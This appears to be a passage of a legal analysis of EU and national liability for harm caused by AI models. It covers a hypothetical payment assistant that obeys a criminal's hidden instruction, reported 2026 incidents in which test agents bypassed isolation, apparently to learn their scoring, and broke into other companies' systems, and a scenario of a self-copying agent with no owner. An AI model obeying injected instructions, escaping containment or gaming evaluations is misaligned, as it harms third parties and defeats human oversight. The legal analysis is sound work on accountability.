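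The delay affects victims directly, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Someone hurt in France cannot demand a model provider's records under Article 9 until France has legislated. Until then, French courts will apply Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code. Kowalski (2026) explains in a report for the Paris Bar that these articles derive from the 1985 directive. The courts must interpret them in line with the new directive as far as the wording permits. They could probably read "product" to include software, but could not easily add a presumption that the Code does not contain. A victim who suffers a loss because of the delay might be able to claim compensation from the French state.

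### Fault-based claims in Germany and France

Victims depend mainly on national law for everything the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The directive preserves national claims based on grounds other than a defect, such as fault. Gsell and Mayrhofer, in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, consider the line between these claims and defect-based claims uncertain. The uncertainty matters most for injuries, because a member state may keep its fault rules but may not create a stricter rule of its own for defective products.

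German law makes it easier to establish fault when a claimant has suffered damage to health, property or another right listed in Paragraph 823(1) of the Civil Code. Since 1968, courts have required a manufacturer to disprove fault once the claimant has proved a defect that arose in the manufacturer's area of responsibility. A company should be able to use this rule if a faulty model damages its machinery, although it cannot use the Product Liability Directive.

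German law is much less helpful for purely financial loss. The victim has to show either that the provider breached a protective statute, which raises the dispute over Article 55 again, or that it intentionally caused harm in a way contrary to public policy (Paragraph 826). Buyers of Volkswagen diesel cars won on the second ground in 2020 because the company had deliberately deceived the vehicle authority. A provider that skipped tests to save time has usually only been careless. But if it knew that its model followed instructions hidden in documents and still advertised the model for payments, it could be liable.

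Under Articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code, anyone who causes damage through fault, including negligence, must compensate for it. Liability is not limited to a list of protected rights, and purely financial loss is recoverable if it is certain and follows directly from the fault. Breaking a legal duty is normally a fault in itself, so a French court has much less reason to ask whom Article 55 of the AI Act protects.

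French courts also let outsiders rely on a breach of someone else's contract. If firm A promised firm B a tested model and did not deliver one, firm B's customer can treat the broken promise as a fault. In July 2024 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, made this route less attractive by holding that the contract's limits on liability also apply to the outsider. Firm A's terms might therefore cap the customer's claim at USD 200, and she would do better to rely on Article 55 or on ordinary negligence. German courts sometimes extend a contract's protection to outsiders, but generally not to someone who has an equivalent claim under her own contract.

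| Harm caused by a model | Product Liability Directive | German fault law | French fault law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or psychological injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to a company's machinery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Purely financial loss | No | Only with a protective statute or intentional harm | Yes |
| Discrimination | No | Possibly, as a violation of personality rights | Yes |

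"Yes" in the table means that the law compensates this kind of harm. A claim can still fail, because in France the claimant must prove fault, and in Germany she must at least prove the defect.

Other EU rules provide remedies for some of the harm that the directive excludes. The rejected job applicant can sue the employer for discrimination, and data-protection law gives people compensation for unlawful automated decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The applicant might use this reasoning against the firm that ranked her CV. It would rarely apply to the developer of the underlying model, which usually does not decide how her data is processed.

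### Judgments against AI developers so far

European courts have already ruled against companies that develop models, but for other kinds of wrongs. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg prohibited xAI from repeating a false claim that its chatbot Grok had made about a campaign group's funding. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for infringing copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. In June 2026 a German court held, in a ruling that was not final, that a search engine's operator was responsible for AI-generated summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to fraud.

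In these cases the claimants could see the harm in the output, and the law already protected their copyright or reputation. They did not have to show how carefully the developer had tested its model. No published judgment in the EU appears to have awarded compensation to someone harmed because a provider tested a general-purpose model badly, so the claim that existing law is enough is still largely a prediction.

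### When the provider is outside the EU

Most leading developers are American, so a European victim also has to find a court that will hear the case and work out which country's law that court will apply.

If the defendant is based in the EU, the victim can sue in the defendant's home country or where the harmful event occurred. If the defendant is based elsewhere, each EU country applies its own rules. German courts accept a case if the wrongful act or the injury took place in Germany. French courts let anyone living in France sue a company from outside the EU, even if the case has no other connection to France. Under EU rules, consumers can generally sue a company in their own country if it directs its business there, but only if they have a contract with it. A model provider's indirect victims have no such contract.

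The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law applies. For damage caused by a product, this is normally the law of the country where the victim lives, provided the product was on sale there. For most other wrongs, it is the law of the country where the damage occurred. The two rules usually lead to the same law, but they can differ for financial loss. A woman who lives in Strasbourg and keeps her savings in a bank in Germany would want French law, which applies if the court treats the AI assistant as a product. Otherwise, the location of her account would favour German law, although the Court of Justice has held that this is not always enough on its own. A clause choosing Californian law in the contract between the model provider and the software firm does not bind her.

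If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the directive also makes its importer and authorised representative liable, so people bringing product claims have a defendant inside the EU. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, and that representative appears to meet the directive's definition of an authorised representative. The representative may have little money, though, and A&O Shearman report that the Bundestag has asked the German government to consider compulsory insurance for representatives. In a fault claim, the representative would be liable only for its own mistakes.

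A victim who wins against the provider itself can collect from its assets in the EU, such as money that European customers owe it. If those assets do not cover the award and the provider is American, she needs an American court to recognise the judgment. US federal courts can also order people and companies in their district to hand over documents for use in a foreign lawsuit, and American disclosure is much broader than disclosure in most European countries. DLA Piper observe that litigants increasingly use documents from US proceedings abroad. This could help a victim get test records that her own courts would not order, if she can afford lawyers in both countries.

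### C's EUR 40,000

C, whose payment assistant obeyed a criminal's hidden instruction, has no product liability claim for the EUR 40,000 she lost. Even if that money counts as her property, the transfer did not destroy or damage it, and recital 24 excludes pure economic loss. The transfer did not corrupt her data either, because her bank records correctly show what happened. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction between harm to people and money lost through an AI agent, and notes that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. C's bank would have to refund an unauthorised payment, but it can argue that she authorised the assistant to pay her bills.

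That leaves a fault claim against firm A, which skipped the tests. If C lives in Germany, she will probably lose. She cannot use the new disclosure rules, which apply only to product claims, and German civil procedure offers only limited ways to obtain documents. Even with the test records, she would have to persuade the court that Article 55 protects individuals against financial loss.

If C lives in France, she has a reasonable chance of compensation. A judge could order disclosure before she sues, the missing tests would probably count as a fault, and French law compensates her kind of loss. Causation is the main difficulty, because firm A can argue that the tests might have missed this weakness. French courts can then compensate her for the lost chance that testing would have led to a fix. If the judge put that chance at 60%, she could receive EUR 24,000. A German judge who was only 60%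 convinced that testing would have led to a fix would normally award nothing.

### If C becomes ill

After losing her savings, C develops severe depression, which a psychiatrist diagnoses. She spends EUR 6,000 on therapy and loses EUR 9,000 in earnings. If firm A released the model after 9 December 2026 and her country has adopted the new rules, she may now have a product claim, because the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.

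She no longer has to prove that firm A was careless, and she can ask for its test records even though the assistant is not high-risk. If firm A defies a court order to disclose them, the court presumes that the model was defective. The criminal's involvement doesn't reduce firm A's liability, and firm B's insolvency matters less because firm A is liable for the whole amount. Firm A could hardly argue that the weakness was scientifically undetectable, since hidden instructions are a well-known form of attack.

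Firm A still has good arguments. It can say that the directive is about safety, and that an assistant that pays the wrong person is unreliable but not unsafe. C can answer that a security weakness can make a product defective, and that people expect a payment tool not to follow instructions from strangers. Firm A can also use the component maker's defence and blame firm B's design. C may find causation even harder to prove. Depression is not a typical result of a faulty payment, so she probably cannot use the presumption for typical damage and will need her psychiatrist's evidence. A court might also consider the illness too remote from the defect.

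Even if she wins, she can recover the EUR 15,000 for therapy and lost earnings, and perhaps something for her suffering, but not the EUR 40,000. The directive compensates losses that result from the illness, and she became ill because she had already lost that money. German fault law would probably treat her the same way, since it protects her health but not her savings. In France she could claim for both her illness and her lost savings in a single fault-based lawsuit.

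Her product claim would be stronger if the model had made her ill directly, for example if a chatbot had persuaded her to stop taking medication for existing depression. She would not have to explain how a lost payment led to her illness, but firm A would compare its chatbot's advice to the newspaper's horseradish remedy.

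## 2026: AI agents that entered other companies' systems, and the renewed dispute

In all the claims so far, somebody had built a product on a model, and the product harmed a person who used it or was subject to it. In 2026 the harm came from tests, when AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, left their developers' test environments and entered other companies' systems. Those companies had bought nothing from the developers, and some of the models were not yet on the market.

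### What the developers acknowledged

In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company's analysts reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not find out whose model it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models involved were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to the American law professor Gabriel Weil in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*

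OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of the risk, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Weil, writing soon afterwards, thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

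The other developers disclosed similar events. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Anthropic revealed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing. Anthropic (September 2026) explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Google admitted that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. OpenAI said that Meta's models had also reached outside systems in tests, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI fordert verpflichtende nationale Sicherheitsregeln für KI*.

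Some incidents affected governments. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that OpenAI apologised after its agent entered an Australian government system. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic did not tell the authorities until months later, apparently because it had only just found the events in its logs.

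The known damage is modest. Hugging Face reported that some internal datasets and credentials had been accessed and that the clean-up could be expensive. Its head, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not sue for now, although he wanted some way to hold developers accountable.

### What a hacked company could claim in the EU

Suppose that in early 2027 firm A is testing an unreleased model, and an agent running on it breaks into D, a web-hosting company in the EU. D pays investigators EUR 90,000, spends EUR 30,000 restoring deleted files and loses EUR 60,000 in revenue while its service is offline. Its total loss is EUR 180,000.

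The Product Liability Directive does not help D, because only human beings can claim under it. It would probably not help D's private customers either. The directive covers the loss of a customer's family photographs, but firm A can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that used an unreleased agent for its ordinary business there might therefore lose the defence, though a safety test in an American data centre is unlikely to count as putting the agent into service.

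The remaining option is national tort law, where the withdrawal left fault-based claims over AI, as Baker McKenzie point out. In Germany, D's position depends on what the agent did. Courts have treated deleting files from somebody's drive as property damage, so if the agent deleted D's files and firm A was careless, D could recover the cost of restoring them and the resulting lost revenue. If the agent only read and copied files, D has suffered a financial loss without property damage. It could then argue that firm A interfered directly with D's business, which German courts protect to a limited extent, but the outcome is uncertain.

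D would struggle to use Germany's criminal hacking laws as protective statutes under Paragraph 823(2) of the Civil Code. These laws protect the owners of computers and data, but the offences require intent. Nobody at firm A meant to hack D, and a model cannot commit a crime. Weil describes the same obstacle in the United States, where the federal computer crime law covers people who access a computer "intentionally".

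French law is more favourable to D, which could recover all three kinds of loss if it proved that firm A was at fault, and might not have to prove fault. Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people strictly liable for damage done by things in their custody, meaning those they use, direct and control. Whether software counts as a "thing" is unsettled. If it does, firm A would probably be the custodian of a model it was testing. Firm A could object that it had lost control of the model. French courts have accepted that argument where someone else had taken control, as when a thief drove off in the defendant's car, but nobody had taken firm A's model.

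If the agent copied personal data, D's customers can also claim compensation from D under data-protection law, unless D proves that its security was adequate. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a well-founded fear that data will be misused can count as damage. If 2,000 customers received EUR 100 each, D would owe EUR 200,000, more than its own loss. The customers would find it harder to sue firm A, which would argue that it never decided why or how anyone should process their data.

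### Who answers for what an agent does

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat in an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable for the break-in, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. This is called vicarious liability. Weil points out that it does not apply to AI agents, because the law does not treat them as employees or as persons with duties of their own. The victim instead has to show that a human or a company was careless.

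In 2019, the Commission's Expert Group recommended that anyone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable for it to the same extent as for the helper. The effect would vary by country, because a French employer is liable for employees acting in the course of their work, while a German one can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised them carefully. The Commission did not include the idea in its 2022 proposal.

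Even if adopted as a reform, vicarious liability might not cover the case people fear most, in which an agent follows a goal of its own that it picked up in training. Weil compares the agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer throws a customer out too roughly, because he is doing his job badly, but not if he leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The agents that broke into Hugging Face resemble the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the goal of OpenAI's test by forbidden means. An agent following its own goal would resemble the bouncer who attacks his rival, and its developer might owe nothing.

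### Whether the developers were at fault

Weil doubts that Hugging Face could easily prove negligence. OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test. Removing safeguards may also have been reasonable, since testing a model with them in place would reveal less about what it can do.

Other evidence suggests fault. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about its security during model testing. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in. A court could ask why nobody was watching agents that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. Fault looks even easier to establish in Anthropic's case, because a misconfigured connection is an ordinary human mistake.

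Fault will also become easier to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that the first developer to face a claim can rely on the lack of precedent, but later ones cannot, since everyone now knows that agents can escape. After July 2026, firm A would struggle to persuade a judge that D's loss was unforeseeable.

D would still need evidence. Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the developers, who may disclose less if they expect to be sued. Hugging Face could not identify the model from its own records. French courts can order disclosure before a lawsuit, but D would first have to know whom to ask.

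The directive that the Commission withdrew would have done little about this. Its presumption could have let courts link a proven lapse, such as poor monitoring, to the agent's escape. But courts could have ordered disclosure only about high-risk systems, and a model in a laboratory has no listed high-risk use. Helping companies like D would therefore require rules that go beyond the 2022 text.

### Whether the AI Act applies before release

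*Catastrophic Liability* argued in 2025 that advanced AI is dangerous during development as well as in use, because a model can escape or be stolen. Four MEPs now say that the EU's current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the AI Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

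The MEPs have a strong textual argument. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks out of a simulation did not plan such a test.

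The Commission can point to the mention of development in Article 55, and to providers' duty to notify it when a model reaches the computing threshold, which can happen long before release. Its 2025 guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run.

Who is right depends on the model:

- If a company tests a model it already sells, with fewer safeguards, the Commission's case is good. The company is a provider of that model and has continuing duties to manage its risks.
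- If a company tests the successor to a model it sells, the answer is uncertain. It is a provider of the old model, but Article 2(8) appears to exclude work on the new one until release.
- If a company has never placed a model on the EU market, it is hard to see how Article 55 could apply, even if its agent attacks a European hospital.

OpenAI's test apparently involved both of the first two kinds of model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, reads the Act as requiring developers to address safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and notes that the recent incidents happened before the models reached that stage. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe.

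The dispute affects only part of D's claim. If Article 55 applied to the test, D could argue that the duty was meant to protect it. Its argument would be stronger than that of C, who lost EUR 40,000 through her payment assistant, because cyberattacks are among the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to consider. Firm A could still reply that one break-in at one hosting company is not a large-scale harm. If Article 55 did not apply, D could rely on the general duty of care, which covers dangerous activities whether or not the defendant sells anything.

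A new liability law for "providers" who "place a model on the market" would not cover laboratory escapes, just as the 2022 proposal's borrowed definitions did not cover general-purpose models. To cover these escapes, the law would have to name the developer, or whoever runs the model, and apply from training onwards.

### The demand for an AI Liability Act

In September four MEPs called on the Commission to propose an AI Liability Act: Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green; Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist; Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal; and Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who had steered the withdrawn directive. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, a Vietnamese report from Brussels, says that they wanted both people and businesses to be able to claim from AI providers, and that supporters saw a gap in the rules on training and testing. Including businesses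 is important because the Product Liability Directive denies such claims to companies like D. *Tackling AI liability* reports that Hacker's 2024 study for Parliament had also recommended covering harm to professional users.

MEPs also put the issue to the Commission in a written question (E-10-2026-003743), which Soares describes as a call to revive the directive. The issue then came up in Parliament's plenary debate on global AI governance on 22 October.

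Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, told the Commission that withdrawing the directive had been a "big mistake" and urged it to bring the legislation forward. His case against leaving safety to AI companies is persuasive, because some of them took a long time to notice what their agents were doing. But if he means the withdrawn text, it would help rejected job applicants much more than companies that were hacked.

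Van Sparrentak went further and asked for a liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that she also told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please Donald Trump. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison suits a chatbot that injures its user, which the Product Liability Directive covers from December. The incidents of 2026 are more like an explosion at the charger factory that breaks the neighbours' windows. Product law has never covered that kind of damage, so her argument for covering testing is stronger than her example.

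Benifei repeated to Jahangir that fines do not compensate victims, and added that fault and causation are hard to show when a system acts autonomously. He also doubts that the AI Office, with about 125 staff, can enforce the Act well enough. An unnamed EU official told AFP that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because it depends on their technology. The debate mostly overlooked this argument for private claims, which is that D can sue without waiting for the Commission to decide whether a case is worth a dispute with the US government.

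Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead the AI Act's amendment in 2026, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet. She argued that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, that parts of it do not yet apply, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. It is reasonable to see how a new law works before adding another, but the parts still to come deal with high-risk uses such as recruitment. They would not have prevented an agent from escaping a test or compensated D. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky replied to Kokalari that escaping agents were themselves a reason for stronger safeguards.

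Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, takes a similar view to Kokalari. At a summit in Dublin in October, she said repeatedly that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Her claim is defensible with regard to prevention, provided the Commission's reading of the testing phase is right. It does not address compensation, which the Act was never designed to provide.

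Voss does not fit the left-right divide. In the debate he called for an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before release, incident notification and liability requirements. His adviser Kai Zenner argues in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that a clear regime would encourage companies to use AI by turning an uncertain exposure into a risk they can price. Zenner wants AI companies to share the liability and disclose evidence, because developers are usually best placed to manage the risk. Such business arguments may persuade more centre-right members than comparisons with exploding chargers would.

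Jozef Síkela, the commissioner speaking for the Commission, defended the withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but there was "big reluctance by the Council" and no agreement in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. The governments' written comments show that his account of the Council is accurate. But those comments concern a different text and date from October 2024, nearly two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a short law on damage done by escaped agents.

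### Proposals for strict liability

Pressure for liability also came from the industry. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue. Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

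Altman's criterion is based on capability rather than computing power, the basis of the AI Act's threshold. Capability is a better measure of the danger, since a small model that can hack is a greater threat to D than a large one that cannot. But the criterion is harder to apply, because somebody has to measure the capability, and a developer that becomes liable once its model passes the test has a reason not to test thoroughly. Regulators would probably have to run the test themselves or require it.

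Weil (2026) goes further in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calling for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He had already argued for strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages in his July article on Hugging Face.

American law already imposes strict liability for activities that remain dangerous no matter how carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI is another such activity, and that the Hugging Face case shows why, since the agents escaped despite precautions that were not obviously careless. Under strict liability, D would have to prove only that firm A's model broke in and how much loss this caused. The court would not have to decide how a careful laboratory isolates a test.

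Mandatory insurance would address the risk that a developer cannot pay damages. Weil would require cover from the time a company starts using a model internally, and perhaps earlier, because harm can occur before release.

Punitive damages are meant to account for losses that nobody could pay or insure. Suppose a type of test has a 1% chance of causing a small break-in and a 0.01% chance of a disaster that costs EUR 10 billion more than the developer could pay. That unpayable EUR 10 billion adds EUR 1 million to the average harm from each test. Courts can charge the developer for this harm only after small break-ins, which happen once in a hundred tests, so they would have to add EUR 100 million to the compensation each time. This would give the developer the right incentive on average, but nobody knows the probabilities.

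That last idea would be difficult to bring to Europe. Most European systems limit damages to the victim's loss, and a German judge would find a EUR 100 million award for D's EUR 180,000 loss unacceptable. Strict liability and insurance are much easier to adopt. European countries have long combined the two for cars, and in 2022 the Commission considered doing the same for especially risky AI.

### Objections

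Porcaro also favours treating advanced AI as an especially dangerous activity, but he notes that American courts developed that rule for injuries and property damage, whereas hacking mostly causes financial loss and data theft. He thinks courts could extend the rule to these losses. An EU law would have to name them expressly, or D would face the same gap under strict liability as it does under German fault law.

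Kahn lists three other downsides of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first is a serious concern for the largest harms, for the same reasons that Weil turns to insurance. The second came up in the 2023 debate, but the incidents highlight another difficulty with open models. A company can at least shut down a test of its own model, but a developer can do nothing about copies of a model it has published. The Indian Express reports that experts also find it less clear who is liable when other people can change the model.

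The third downside is that developers may start competing with the firms that build on their models. Suppose a developer earns EUR 1 from each customer of a bookkeeping firm that builds on its model, while the firm charges that customer EUR 10. If the developer has to pay for all the harm whether or not it sells the bookkeeping software itself, it may prefer to sell it, so that it controls how people use the model and keeps the whole EUR 10. This would hurt European software firms in particular, since most of them build on other companies' models. Strict liability limited to harm during development and testing would avoid the problem, because no customer is involved yet.

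*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should …*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that strict liability has fatal gaps for highly capable AI, often rests on faulty analogies and will struggle to win political support. The point about analogies is somewhat persuasive. Keeping a tiger endangers the neighbours for little public benefit, whereas a laboratory that tests a model for hacking skills is partly trying to protect the public. Making the laboratory pay for every accident could discourage such tests.

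That risk looks small for accidents like those of 2026. If one test in a hundred caused a loss the size of D's, strict liability would add an average of EUR 1,800 to the cost of each test. A developer that skipped tests to save this money would release a model it understood less well, and might face far larger claims later. Developers would more likely spend a little more on isolating their tests, which is what the rule is meant to achieve.

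A stronger objection to strict liability than any of these is that fault law may adapt on its own. Each published incident makes the next one more foreseeable and gives courts a clearer idea of what careful containment involves. If D could see firm A's logs, D might well win without strict liability. Extending the rules on disclosure of evidence to cover harm from tests would be a smaller change than strict liability and would probably help most victims of careless developers. It would not help victims in cases where the developer was careful and the agent escaped anyway.

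Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that neither rule covers an agent with no owner. In all the incidents above, a company eventually came forward. But if an agent copied itself to rented computers and kept running after its developer closed down, D would have nobody to sue and could get compensation only from its own insurance or a public fund.

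### Who would pay under the American proposals

American law is a useful comparison because similar lawsuits and bills there lead to payments to different people. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Because the state is the claimant, the lawsuit resembles enforcement by the AI Office more than a claim by D. If California wins, the court's ruling on whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough could still help later claimants.

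California also has a law, AB 316, that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so victims are not guaranteed compensation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Bills in Rhode Island and New York are narrower. According to Weil, they would make the developer pay, however careful it had been, if the conduct would be wrongful for a human and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model had intended it or been negligent. D's case involves no user and no such company, so firm A would owe the compensation. For C, the result would depend on whether firm B was negligent in letting its assistant pay unknown accounts without asking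 her. If it was, firm A would not have to pay regardless of care, and C would be left with an insolvent defendant and a fault claim against firm A.
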